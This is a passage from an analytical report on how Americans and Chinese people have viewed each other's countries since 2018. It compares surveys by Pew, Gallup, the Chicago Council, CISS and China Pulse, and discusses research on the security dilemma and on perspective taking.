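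Events explain the recovery less well, because it began before relations improved. Gallup recorded a 9-point rise in favorable opinion in February 2025, weeks into Trump's second term. Pew's spring 2025 poll found the first softening in five years, although Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025) noted that it took place amid escalating trade tensions. Perhaps the pandemic and the balloon were fading from memory, which would explain why Republicans and Democrats both warmed to China that year. But opinion does not always recover so quickly. After Tiananmen, the favorable share in Gallup's polls did not reach 50 percent again until 2017.

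**Trump's softer tone.** Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) dates bipartisan distrust of China to Trump's first term and its softening to his second. If Trump's friendlier approach since the October 2025 truce caused the softening, Republicans' views should have softened most. Partisans tend to follow their own leaders, and 71 percent of Republicans trust Trump to make good decisions about China, compared with 11 percent of Democrats.

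Pew found almost no change among Republicans by January or March 2026. Just before the Beijing summit, six in ten Republicans still wanted less trade with China even if it meant higher prices, and seven in ten wanted fewer Chinese students, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran and world standing?* (2026). Both shares were about the same as in July 2025.

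After the summit there are signs of a shift. The Chicago Council's July 2026 figures for MAGA and other Republicans imply how many Republicans favored engagement overall. If 63 percent of the MAGA group wanted to limit China's power, at most 37 percent favored engagement, so the total is at most

0.61 × 37 + 0.39 × 57 ≈ 45 percent.

The true figure for Republicans is probably about 44 percent, since a few people give no answer. That is about 11 points higher than the 33 percent in July 2025, with a margin of error of about 6 points if each survey included around 640 Republicans. The figure for Democrats barely changed over the same year, from 66 percent to somewhere between 64 and 72. If Republicans are three in ten respondents, they account for most of the 4-point national rise.

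That timing suggests the summit was a cause, but MAGA Republicans, presumably the group most inclined to follow Trump, remain the most opposed to engagement. Their support for it may have risen from an even lower level, but the Chicago Council's 2026 figures include no earlier number for them. In a poll of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), the "enemy" share also fell, from 61 percent in mid-March to 47 percent on May 11 and 12, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing. Anticipation of the summit might explain that drop, but the share had been 48 percent in June 2025 and 55 percent in January 2026, so it may just be volatile.

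**Democrats reacting against Trump.** The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that Democrats' support for engagement with China rose by 19 points in a year, to 66 percent, and that their average thermometer rating of China rose from 29 to 42. Their support for banning sales of sensitive technology to China fell from 78 to 56 percent. The report suggests that Democrats who had accepted a competitive policy under Biden disliked Trump's version of it, and that the tariffs and the higher prices they caused made trade with China look better.

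The tariff part of this explanation is plausible, as only 14 percent of Democrats supported higher tariffs on Chinese goods. But opposition to Trump is not enough to explain Democrats' views of China. During the first trade war, the share of Democrats with a favorable view fell from 40 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2019 in Pew's phone polls. The Republican share fell further, from 37 to 20 percent, so dislike of Trump may have softened the Democrats' decline. Democrats' views also did not cool once Trump befriended Xi, as their thermometer rating of China was 42 in October 2025 and 45 in July 2026. Opposition to Trump cannot explain why Republicans warmed to China between 2023 and 2025 either.

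**Younger people's media.** In a CNN report, Yeung linked Pew's spring 2026 results to curiosity about Chinese culture and entertainment on Western social media. Jin and Kafura mention the same trend, including a joke among young Americans that they are in a "very Chinese time" of their lives.

Pew's thermometer ratings are evidence against media being the main cause of the recovery. In September 2026, adults under 50 gave China an average of 42, and older adults gave it 31. According to Guancha, both averages had risen since 2021, and the gap between them had stayed at roughly 10 degrees for a decade. If videos that mostly reach the young were driving the change, the gap should have widened. The age gap in support for engagement did widen between 2024 and 2025, but younger people's stronger opposition to tariffs could also have caused that. The media young Americans watch has not made them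 admire the Chinese government. In a June 2026 poll by the Reagan Institute, a conservative policy center, 73 percent of the youngest adults and 75 percent of the oldest were concerned about Chinese censorship and surveillance, according to Focus Taiwan.

**Disillusion with the United States.** *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) found that most Americans think U.S. power is declining, and nearly two-thirds think China's power now equals or exceeds it. This disillusion is strongest among the groups that have recently warmed most toward China. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other Countries* (2026) found that Democrats tend to think the United States is not respected abroad and does not contribute to peace. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, Democrats and independents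 named weakening democracy and government corruption at home as the top threats to the country, well ahead of any foreign threat.

Worry about corruption in Washington could easily make China seem less urgent, but it is harder to see why it would make anyone like China. Believing that China is strong does not reliably make Americans like it either. The share who called China the world's leading economic power was 53 percent in 2012 and 50 percent in 2021, while its favorable rating fell from 41 percent to 20 percent. Republicans had also warmed to China by 2025, though they think better of America's standing. Still, opinion has shifted abroad as well, which disillusion with the United States explains better than American party politics does. ABC News' *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump in many nations* (2026) reported on a Pew survey in which many publics that used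 to prefer the United States now rate China higher.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole record. The trade war and then the pandemic probably caused most of the decline. Fading memories could explain the first part of the recovery, when views of China improved in both parties, and reaction to the tariffs could explain the Democrats' shift in 2025. Trump's diplomacy may have improved some Republicans' views in mid-2026. Disillusion with the United States and dislike of Trump are especially hard to separate, because the same people tend to have both. Pew could help separate them by using its panel to check whether the Democrats who lost faith in the United States were also the ones who warmed to China.

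### Where the polls disagree

In February 2026, Gallup found that 34 percent of Americans viewed China favorably, and Pew found 27 percent the next month. Gallup interviews people by phone and Pew mostly online, which probably explains much of the gap.

The polls also differ on when opinion was at its worst. Gallup's low clearly came in February 2023, the month of the balloon. The share of Americans who told Pew they had a favorable view of China was also lowest that year, but the share who called China an enemy peaked in 2024, when the Chicago Council's thermometer rating reached its low. The council's 2024 and 2026 reports put that low at 26 degrees, but its 2025 report gives 24 for August 2024, which makes the first year of recovery look 2 degrees larger.

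Polls about threats show less softening toward China. When the Reagan Institute asked which country was the greatest threat to the United States, 21 percent of Americans named China in November 2018, and 48 percent did in a later poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Hegseth Plan To Refocus Army Near Home Popular, Appetite for Intervention Persists*. Pew Research Center found a decline from 2023 on its version of the question, but China still ranked first at 42 percent, followed by Russia at 25 percent.

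The newest figures raise some doubt about whether the warming has continued. In May 2026, just after the Beijing summit, 54 percent of Americans told YouGov that China was unfriendly or an enemy. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports a total of 60 percent (32 percent "unfriendly" and 28 percent "enemy") for November 20 to 23, days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The May poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If November's was similar, a rise of 6 points is about the most that sampling error would normally produce. At the least, Americans did not see China as any friendlier by this measure after two more summits.

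### Warmer feelings without trust

The share of Americans with confidence in Xi has doubled since 2023, to 17 percent. Only 2 percent have a lot of confidence in him, and 36 percent have none. Leaving out people who had never heard of Xi or gave no answer, about 19 percent were confident in March 2026, close to the 20 percent in Pew's online poll in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

Americans also see China as less dangerous than they did a few years ago, but not as harmless. The share who call China's territorial ambitions a critical threat fell from 52 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2026, and support for sending US troops if China invades Taiwan fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent. But in the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 68 percent still wanted to ban sales of sensitive technology to China. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), from November,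 found that seven in ten think it important for the US military to defend Taiwan. Hernandez Ramones reports that Russia, rather than China, received the coldest rating of the 18 countries in Pew's September survey.

Many Americans want better relations with a country they regard as hostile. In YouGov's May poll, 54 percent called China unfriendly or an enemy, but 35 percent wanted a closer relationship. Only 15 percent wanted a more distant one, down from 33 percent three years earlier. Over the same period, the share who put taking a strong stand on Taiwan ahead of good relations with China fell from 51 to 34 percent, while the share who put good relations first rose from 24 to 36 percent.

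## What people in China think of the United States

Most people in China dislike the United States and want their government to retaliate when the United States raises tariffs, but they also think trade with Americans is good for China. Three survey projects have measured these views since 2023. Their questions and methods differ, so only a few of their results can show a change over time.

### The three projects

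CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, has surveyed adults in mainland China online for three annual reports. The April 2024 survey had 2,662 respondents. The next had 2,000, surveyed on July 1 to 11 or September 5 to 11, 2025. CISS's 2024 report gives the averages for 2023 but not that year's sample size or exact dates. In the 2024 sample, 85 percent had a university or vocational college education, compared with about a fifth of Chinese adults. Only 7 percent of the sample were over 60.

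The Chicago Council and the Carter Center polled people in China by telephone. Interviewers for NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, called random mobile numbers from April 25 to June 16, 2025, and completed 1,002 interviews. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, gives a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Random dialing avoids relying on volunteers, but respondents had to tell a stranger what they thought of the United States over a state-owned phone network. Only 17 percent called the United States a friend of China, and 83 percent said it was not. About as few, 18 percent, called Japan a friend.

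China Pulse, the Carter Center's project with Emory University, used an online panel for both its pilot (July 7 to August 15, 2025) and its full survey (October 27, 2025, to January 1, 2026). Zeller and colleagues report that respondents' average rating of the United States fell from 37 out of 100 in the pilot to 34 in the full survey, while the share of respondents who saw the country as a threat to China's national security rose from 61 to 73 percent.

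### Whether China Pulse's two surveys are comparable

The researchers used the pilot to test their questions, and they compare the two surveys only where they consider the wording unchanged. The Chinese wording of the threat question did change very slightly, from roughly "has posed" a threat in the summer to "poses" a threat in the winter. That change is unlikely to explain a 12-point rise. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, since the rise would be more than six standard errors if these were random samples with a design effect of 1.5.

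A bigger worry is that the two samples may have contained different kinds of people. Zeller and colleagues describe quotas for age, gender and region in the full survey but not in the pilot. However, ratings of the United States fell in every demographic group. Among people earning at least 200,000 yuan a year, for example, the average fell from 43 to 40, the same drop as in the whole sample. A different mix of ages or incomes therefore probably did not cause the decline. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that feelings toward Taiwan warmed slightly over the same months, so the winter respondents did not simply rate everything lower. The two surveys are comparable enough to suggest that opinion of the United States worsened in late 2025, but the exact size of the change is uncertain.

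### The trend since 2018

In Pew's last poll in mainland China, in 2016, half of respondents had a favorable opinion of the United States. The next useful evidence comes from repeated online surveys by the University of California San Diego's China Data Lab, in which respondents' average rating of the United States fell by about one point on a ten-point scale between June 2019 and May 2020. In a 2020 Eurasia Group Foundation poll cited by Kafura and colleagues, 39 percent of Chinese respondents viewed the United States favorably, 28 percent unfavorably and 33 percent neutrally.

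A Carter Center and Emory University survey of almost 2,500 people, reported in Responsible Statecraft's *Poll*, adds a figure for late summer 2024. The table lists the results by date. A dash means the detail is missing from the report that cites the poll.

| When | Pollster | Method and sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Eurasia Group Foundation | – | Favorable opinion | 39% |
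| 2023 | CISS | Online | Favorability, 1 to 5 | 2.19 |
| April 2024 | CISS | Online, 2,662 | Favorability, 1 to 5 | 1.85 |
| Late summer 2024 | Carter Center and Emory | Almost 2,500 | Favorable opinion | 23.5% |
| April–June 2025 | Chicago Council and Carter Center | Phone, 1,002 | "Friend" of China | 17% |
| July–August 2025 | China Pulse pilot | Online, 1,428 | Thermometer, 0 to 100 | 37 |
| July and September 2025 | CISS | Online, 2,000 | Favorability, 1 to 5 | 2.38 |
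| October 2025–January 2026 | China Pulse | Online, 2,506 | Thermometer, 0 to 100 | 34 |

In the table, only the CISS averages and the two China Pulse ratings repeat the same measure in a similar way. The figures of 39 percent in 2020, 23.5 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025 are not reliable evidence of a decline, because they come from three pollsters. The 2025 figure also comes from a different question, about whether the United States is a friend, and people can have a favorable opinion of a country without considering it one.

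On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of the United States in the CISS surveys was about 30 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The fall in 2024 may have had little to do with the United States. Japan's average fell even more, by 0.51 points out of 5, and so did the averages of every other country or bloc that CISS compared, except Russia, though not necessarily by as much. Perhaps Chinese respondents had grown warier of foreigners in general, or the 2024 panel included more people who disliked them. In the same report, the share expecting the world to become less secure over the next five years rose from 34 to 57 percent, which fits the first explanation.

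The recovery in 2025 looks more specific to the United States, because Russia's average fell slightly that year, from 3.66 to 3.49. The timing is surprising, since the recovery came within months of a tariff war. One possible reason is that many respondents thought China had done well in that dispute. In CISS's 2025 survey, about a third said the United States was losing more from the trade war, and fewer than a tenth said China was. Roughly half said both were losing.

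None of these figures covers 2018, 2021 or 2022. Polls by Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, are a poor way to fill the gap because the paper also campaigns for particular views of the United States.

There is little evidence from after the 2026 summits. China Pulse was partway through a new survey of 2,500 adults when Trump visited Beijing in May. *Wary but Willing* (2026), the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' introduction to an interview with the researchers, reports mixed results, with cooler views of China's neighbors but continued strong support for trade cooperation with the United States. It gives no new rating of the United States itself. According to U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *What China Actually Thinks*, the researchers had also adjusted some questions, which limits comparison with the winter survey. Xi's trip to Washington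 in September almost certainly came too late to affect the answers.

### Taiwan, trade and containment

Two surveys asked about threats in different ways, and Taiwan and the economy ranked highest in both. In the phone survey, 57 percent called a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan a major threat to China, and 55 percent said the same of economic competition with the United States. In the winter China Pulse survey, about 61 percent of the whole sample saw the US position on Taiwan as a threat, and about 58 percent saw US influence on trade and the world economy as one.

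Far fewer people worry about American ideas. About 23 percent of the China Pulse sample saw American political values such as democracy and human rights as a threat. In 2024 CISS asked which American influence most seriously challenged China's internal stability. Economic policy was chosen by 46 percent, military power and alliances by 35 percent, and American cultural values and "democracy and human rights" by 7 percent each. Yet more than 40 percent in the same survey thought the United States was pursuing "peaceful evolution," the party's term for foreign efforts to change China's political system without war. Many respondents seem to believe that the United States is trying to do this, but they don't seem very afraid that it will succeed.

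The belief that Washington wants to hold China back is much more common. In April 2024, 88 percent of CISS's respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, and 79 percent agreed in 2025. Respondents could agree with more than one statement about American strategy, and the share who thought the United States hoped to cooperate for shared prosperity rose from 6 to 15 percent, while the share who thought it wanted healthy competition rose from 8 to 13 percent. Even after that improvement, a large majority would have reason to suspect an American proposal to limit AI, since a limit could also slow China down.

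Washington's restrictions on chips fit this belief well. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 40 percent of people in the winter China Pulse survey wanted Beijing to respond to continued restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need from China. Another 35 percent preferred investing in China's own chip industry, 21 percent wanted to get around the controls through third countries, and only 4 percent chose negotiation. The answers add up to 100 percent, so people apparently had to pick one, and some who chose limits on rare earths may see them as a way to force Washington to negotiate.

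### Trade on equal terms

In the phone survey, 71 percent said that trade with the United States does more to strengthen China's national security than to weaken it. More than half called trade the most important basis of the relationship, twice as many as chose common security interests. Nearly half of CISS's respondents in 2025 thought the two countries had benefited equally from trade since China joined the World Trade Organization, while 32 percent thought China had gained more and only 9 percent thought the United States had.

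Some of the people who fear American economic power must also want to do business with the United States, because both groups are so large. In the China Pulse survey, 75 percent of respondents said the two countries had common interests in trade, 71 percent in global security and 68 percent in technological innovation. These are the subjects on which the governments clash most, but the answers make sense if people think conflict over them would hurt both sides badly. Respondents' most common explanation for why a trade agreement might come about, at 45 percent, was that tariffs cost both countries too much.

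Chinese support for an agreement depends on its terms. In trade talks, 57 percent expected a balanced deal with low tariffs on both sides, 29 percent expected large American concessions, and only 5 percent expected China to make large concessions. If Washington started another trade war, 62 percent would want Beijing to retaliate even if that harmed China's economy. When CISS asked about tariffs without mentioning economic harm, 85 percent supported countermeasures. About four in five of those supporters cited national dignity as a reason, more than cited protecting industries or gaining bargaining power.

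Kafura and colleagues found that 61 percent of Chinese respondents wanted Beijing to either cooperate with the United States or limit American power, depending on the situation. Another 23 percent wanted mainly friendly cooperation, and 15 percent wanted mainly to limit American power.

### The American government and ordinary Americans

In April 2024, 81 percent of CISS's respondents had an unfavorable view of the US government and its policies, but 82 percent had a neutral or favorable view of ordinary Americans. Judging by the labels on CISS's chart, about 70 percent were neutral toward ordinary Americans and little more than a tenth were favorable.

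That may explain why goodwill toward Americans does not stop people from wanting to retaliate against them. In the China Pulse survey, 40 percent wanted the Chinese government to match U.S. visa policies by restricting Americans who work and study in China, while 32 percent preferred to keep the rules unchanged. People can think an American student has done nothing wrong and still want to restrict her visa because the U.S. government restricted visas for Chinese people.

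Only 29 percent thought the two countries had common interests in education, which Zeller and colleagues see as a break with the past. But the share was already low in April 2024, when CISS asked a similar question and only 18 percent chose education. In the same survey, 73 percent wanted China to keep encouraging its students to go to Europe and the United States. Few people seem to see education as an interest the two governments share, even when they would be happy for their own children to study abroad.

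### Age, income and education

Younger people in China are friendlier to the United States than older people are, and younger Americans are likewise friendlier to China. Some of the difference in China probably reflects attitudes to foreigners in general. In CISS's 2025 survey, average favorability across all the countries included was 2.68 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 44 and 2.28 among those aged 60 and over.

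Older respondents are also more confident that China would win a trade dispute. In the winter China Pulse survey, 34 percent of people over 40 expected the United States to make large concessions, compared with 25 percent of younger people. Support for costly retaliation was 63 percent among the older group and 57 percent among the younger. A gap this small deserves little weight, because some of the Carter Center's subgroup figures do not average to the published totals. For instance, it reports that 57 percent of the whole sample expected a balanced deal, but gives figures of 60 percent for men and 57 percent for women.

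Income makes a bigger difference. Only 42 percent of the wealthiest respondents in the China Pulse survey, a small group, considered the United States a threat, compared with 73 percent overall. Wealthier people are more likely to have traveled, studied or done business abroad, and they may have more to lose from a conflict. In CISS's 2024 survey, 43 percent of those earning more than 1 million yuan a year strongly approved of foreigners coming to China to study, work and do business, compared with 26 percent of those earning the least.

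More educated people in China tend to view the United States more warmly, but they are also more likely to see it as a threat. In the phone survey, people with a college education were somewhat more likely to call the United States a friend, but also more likely to see conflict over Taiwan and economic competition as major threats. In China Pulse, the best-educated respondents gave the United States higher ratings, yet 75 percent of them called it a threat, slightly more than in the whole sample. They may know more about the United States, including what they admire and what its government could do to China.

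### The influence of state media

People in China learn about the United States largely from media that the Communist Party supervises. In CISS's 2025 survey, 81 percent said they relied on news reports to understand other countries, and 70 percent said they relied on social media, which is also censored. The effect of this coverage on opinion is hard to separate from the effect of events, because coverage usually changes when events do.

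CISS's news experiment avoids that problem because all its groups answered during the same survey. Those who read a neutral article rated the United States about 9 points higher than those who read nothing. If respondents' usual news were neutral, one more neutral article should have made little difference. The gap therefore suggests that their usual news is more hostile than the article, although reading it may instead have made them feel freer to give a milder answer.

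Reading an article had less effect on what people wanted Beijing to do. Among those who read nothing, 56 percent completely supported countermeasures against American tariffs, compared with 49 percent of those who read positive news. If there were 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, so the effect may be very small. The experiment also measured opinion right after people read the article, so it can't show whether they still felt the same a week later.

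On May 12, 2025, partway through the phone survey, the two governments announced that they would cut tariffs. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the announcement to 20 percent after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. Judging from the published averages, roughly half the interviews came before the deal. With groups of that size, the margins of error on the two changes are about 6 and 7 points, so both rises are probably real. The share who believed that trade strengthens China's security rose from 68 to 74 percent, which sampling error could explain. Respondents may have been reacting to the deal itself, to the way state television presented it, or to both.

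Answers about the war in Ukraine changed even more. In April 2024, 42 percent of CISS's respondents said that "other third parties" were mainly responsible for the war. That description fits the United States and NATO, which Chinese state media had often blamed. In 2025 only 4 percent gave that answer, and the share holding both Russia and Ukraine responsible had doubled to 70 percent. By then Trump was pressing both countries to negotiate. Such a large change in one year suggests that many people had no firm view of Washington's role, and so would readily change their answers if American policy or Chinese coverage changed.

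The party's influence does not depend only on blocking foreign news, because many people may never look for another account of the United States even when they could find one. In the mid-2010s, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools for getting around censorship, but the students made little use of them to read foreign news. Students who were also encouraged to read it kept doing so afterward and became more critical of the Chinese government.

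### Whether the two publics moved together

Chinese and American views of each other both worsened as the trade war began and the pandemic spread. Chinese ratings of the United States in the China Data Lab's surveys fell between mid-2019 and May 2020, and Americans' opinion of China had been falling since 2018. Both publics also seem to have been near their most hostile in 2023 or 2024. The American polls reached their lows then, and the lowest of CISS's three averages came in April 2024. But three surveys could easily have missed the real low point in China, which may have come before 2023.

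By 2025 the two publics' views of each other had recovered somewhat and were almost equally cold. Americans gave China an average of 35 on the thermometer in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' survey that year, and China Pulse's summer respondents gave the United States 37. The Chinese average then fell to 34 by winter, while the American average rose to 39 by July 2026, according to Kafura. The share of Americans calling China an enemy in Pew's polls had also fallen by January 2026, just after China Pulse found more people in China calling the United States a threat.

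The timing of the Chinese decline is puzzling, because nearly all the winter interviews took place after Trump and Xi agreed to their truce on October 30. If the tariff cuts in May improved opinion, we might expect the truce to have done the same. It may have. Relations had worsened in the weeks before the truce, when no China Pulse survey was under way, so opinion could have dropped sharply in early October and then partly recovered. American arms sales to Taiwan and Chinese military exercises around the island may also have offset the truce's effect on opinion.

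Shared events can explain why opinion soured in both countries at about the same time, but they explain less of what followed. Much of the warming in American views of China in 2025 came from Democrats, perhaps in reaction to Trump's tariffs. Chinese opinion has no similar party divide, and the tariffs gave people in China no reason to like the United States more. A trade truce may remove the main source of friction for many Americans, while many Chinese people would still be concerned about Taiwan and American efforts to contain China.

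## What each public believes the other country wants

In March 2026, 78 percent of Americans said that China wants to play a dominant role in the world. In 2025, 79 percent of Chinese respondents to a CISS survey agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. Both beliefs are about the other country's intentions, which are only one part of trust.

The near match between the two figures is a coincidence. The Americans had to choose one of three roles for China, while CISS's respondents could agree with several statements about American strategy. The Chicago Council's polls allow closer comparisons because the council asked both publics some of the same questions.

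### Dominance

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has asked about world leadership in three ways. The 2026 figures come from the council, and the others come from Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*.

| Who answered | What the question was about | Dominant role | Shared leadership | No leadership role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, March 2026 | The role China *wants* to play | 78% | 11% | 8% |
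| Chinese, April–June 2025 | The role China *should* play | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| Americans, 2023 | The role the United States *should* play | 22% | 66% | 12% |

The council's summary compares the 78 percent of Americans with the 41 percent of Chinese who "agree." But the Chinese respondents were saying what China should do, not what it wants. A Chinese respondent could prefer shared leadership and still think, as most Americans do, that Beijing is after dominance. The 37-point gap therefore does not measure how wrong Americans are about China. The Chinese answers do show that an American who assumes most Chinese people want their country to dominate the world is probably mistaken.

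Even that finding needs some caution. Chinese officials often say that China will never seek hegemony, and some respondents may have thought "shared" was the safer answer to give a phone interviewer. Smeltz and Dong suggest that official rhetoric has divided opinion by moving from combative "wolf warrior" diplomacy to talk of a shared future for mankind. Some of that rhetoric is also ambiguous. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* quotes Xi's phrase about China "moving closer to center stage," which an American could easily hear as a claim to dominance and a Chinese listener as a claim to equal standing.

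The second and third rows make a fairer comparison because both publics said what their own country should do. Chinese respondents were almost twice as likely as Americans to choose dominance. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, although the polls were two years apart and used different methods. Among Republicans, 36 percent wanted the United States to dominate, which is much closer to the Chinese figure than the 16 percent among Democrats.

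The Chinese public may have come to want a larger world role for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that a considerable part of the public thought China should not lead the world, or should lead only jointly with the United States. By 2025, only one in nine wanted China to have no leadership role. Nine in ten wanted it to take an active part in world affairs, while six in ten Americans wanted the same for the United States. Chinese respondents were also more likely than Americans to call their own country the greatest in the world, by 69 to 53 percent. Carnegie found that people who think their own country exceptional do not necessarily think badly of the other, though Americans may mistake such confidence for hostility.

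In the United States, 89 percent of Republicans, 76 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of independents believe that China wants to dominate. Yet roughly two-thirds of Democrats favor cooperation and engagement with China, so at least four in ten Democrats must hold both views. In the same polling, 37 percent of Americans called China a rival and only 21 percent called it an adversary in conflict with the United States, down from 29 percent in 2021. More than half of Americans must therefore believe that China wants to dominate but not regard it as an adversary.

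### Cooperating and limiting at the same time

In 2025 the Chicago Council gave both publics the same three choices for policy toward the other country: friendly cooperation, actively limiting its power, or each of these when appropriate. Sixty percent of Americans and 61 percent of Chinese respondents chose the third option. Eighteen percent of Americans chose cooperation and 18 percent chose limits, compared with 23 percent and 15 percent of Chinese respondents.

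This is the best-matched comparison available, and it supports the claim that neither public wants an all-out contest. The 5-point difference on cooperation means little, because its margin of error is about 4 points and the Americans answered online while the Chinese respondents spoke to an interviewer.

Americans and Chinese who choose a mixture agree less than their shared answer suggests, because each respondent decides when limits are appropriate. An American might be thinking of limits on advanced chips, and a Chinese respondent of limits on American warships near Taiwan. They would choose the same answer, but each would object strongly to the limits the other wanted.

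Americans' answers also change when they can choose a mixture of cooperation and limits. When the council's July 2025 survey offered only cooperation or limits, 53 percent chose cooperation. With the mixture as a third option, only 18 percent did. So most of the "majority for engagement" in that year's headlines seem to prefer some of both. An AI agreement could suit them well, since it would be a form of cooperation that also limits what China can build.

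### The survey after Xi's visit

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Chicago Council asked Americans more directly about Chinese intentions between September 25 and October 5, 2026, within days of Xi's state visit. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), Americans believe that China wants to replace the United States as the world's dominant power. This is a stronger claim than the one in the March poll, because China could play "a dominant role" alongside the United States. EconoTimes gives no percentage, so it is not possible to tell from its account whether the summit made any difference.

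Respondents of all parties still thought it very important to avoid a military conflict with China. They viewed the Chinese government and Communist Party negatively but the Chinese people favorably, much as CISS's respondents distinguished the US government from ordinary Americans.

The parties differed over how much Chinese power they could accept. Democrats saw China as a technological equal and were divided over whether they were comfortable with it as a global power alongside the United States. Most Democrats called cooperation on shared problems such as climate change and arms control a very important goal. Republicans thought China's overall power lagged behind America's and were uncomfortable with it catching up. Brookings' *How do Americans view China?* (2026), a podcast episode about the results, also discusses divides between generations.

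The party more confident of American strength is also more worried about China. This fits the finding of *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of power and threat perception, that a sense of power tends to increase how much threat people see. In an American experiment, rising power led people to perceive more threat than declining power did. In US government documents from the Cold War, a stronger sense of American power went with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. In 2025, 70 percent of Chinese respondents thought China was at least equal to the United States in military power. If the pattern holds for the Chinese public, this confidence would tend to increase the threat they see.

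### How two defensive publics can each see an aggressor

Both publics could be right about their own country and wrong about the other. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz called the underlying problem the security dilemma. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022), a state that builds weapons or forms alliances to make itself safer tends to make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Both sides can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack.

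Misreading makes the problem worse. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary American from earlier, thinks it equally likely that Beijing wants dominance and that it mainly wants security. She then learns that China is rapidly building up its forces. A government that wanted dominance would almost certainly do that, say with 95 percent probability. Her conclusion should depend on how likely a government that mainly wanted security would be to do the same.

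- If Ruth thinks China has nothing to fear from the United States, she may put that chance at 20 percent. The probability that Beijing wants dominance rises from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83 percent.
- If she realizes that many people in China fear the United States, she may put it at 80 percent. The probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent.

The news about China is the same in both cases, but Ruth understands how her own country looks from Beijing in only one of them. A Chinese citizen can make the same mistake about American chip controls. If he is sure that China threatens nobody, he will see no defensive reason for the controls and conclude that Washington wants to keep China down.

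Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who visited the Soviet Union, noticed in 1961 that Soviet citizens' distorted picture of the United States closely resembled Americans' picture of the Soviet Union. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) sees the same resemblance between American and Chinese views today, since each government describes the other as expansionist. She adds, however, that Chinese observers tend to see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

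### Imagining the other side's position

If this account is right, asking people to see the situation from the other side should make them less suspicious. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested this with a survey experiment in both countries, in which each public responded to the other. The experiment prompted people to take the other side's perspective and measured how this affected the policies they preferred.

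Both publics showed the thinking behind the security dilemma, Chinese respondents more than American ones. Perspective taking changed people's policy preferences, but it often led them to prefer escalation to cooperation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, explains that the direction depended on what people already believed about the adversary. That makes sense, because people who believe Beijing is frightened may want to reassure it when they imagine its point of view, while those who believe it wants dominance may imagine it looking for weakness and become keener to show strength.

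*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzes data from surveys and experiments in both countries and reaches a more hopeful result. It found that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, although very little of the effect came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. The two studies may be compatible, because support for escalation could fall slightly on average while rising among people who started out most hostile, whom advocates of an agreement would most need to persuade.

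Other attempts to soften threat perceptions have had little success. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma:

- that it can be possible to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- that the two economies depend on each other
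- that both countries have nuclear weapons
- that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of the four prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, but a survey prompt is a weak treatment. Reading that defensive and offensive weapons differ gives people less reason to feel safe than watching inspectors confirm it for several years, so the result is better evidence about the effect of speeches than about the effect of a working agreement.

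Perspective taking may also fail because people are bad at it. Landau-Wells asked some Americans why they thought climate change or illegal immigration was dangerous, and asked others to guess how people with that concern would answer. The main study had 839 participants. Those who shared the concern guessed better than chance. Those who did not share it gave plausible answers less often than random guessing would have, though their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Shared beliefs about the danger predicted accuracy better than shared party or ideology did. The participants were guessing about other Americans, and an American who sees nothing threatening about the United States faces a harder task working out why someone in China fears it.

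Skill at perspective taking in a laboratory also does not seem to carry over to politics. Abbe describes an experiment in which participants moved objects on a grid at the request of a partner who could not see all of them. American students failed to fully consider the partner's view in 24 percent of trials, while Chinese students almost never made that mistake. (A similar study of British and Taiwanese adults found the same biases in both groups.) Yet in the experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, Chinese respondents showed more security dilemma thinking than Americans did.

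In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves argue that considering issues from other countries' perspectives raises Americans' support for international agreements, because they then weigh more than their own country's interests. But partisan loyalties weaken the effect, and Landau-Wells notes that it appeared only among people with particular partisan leanings. An appeal to consider China's position might therefore persuade only some Americans.

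### Correcting mistakes about the other public

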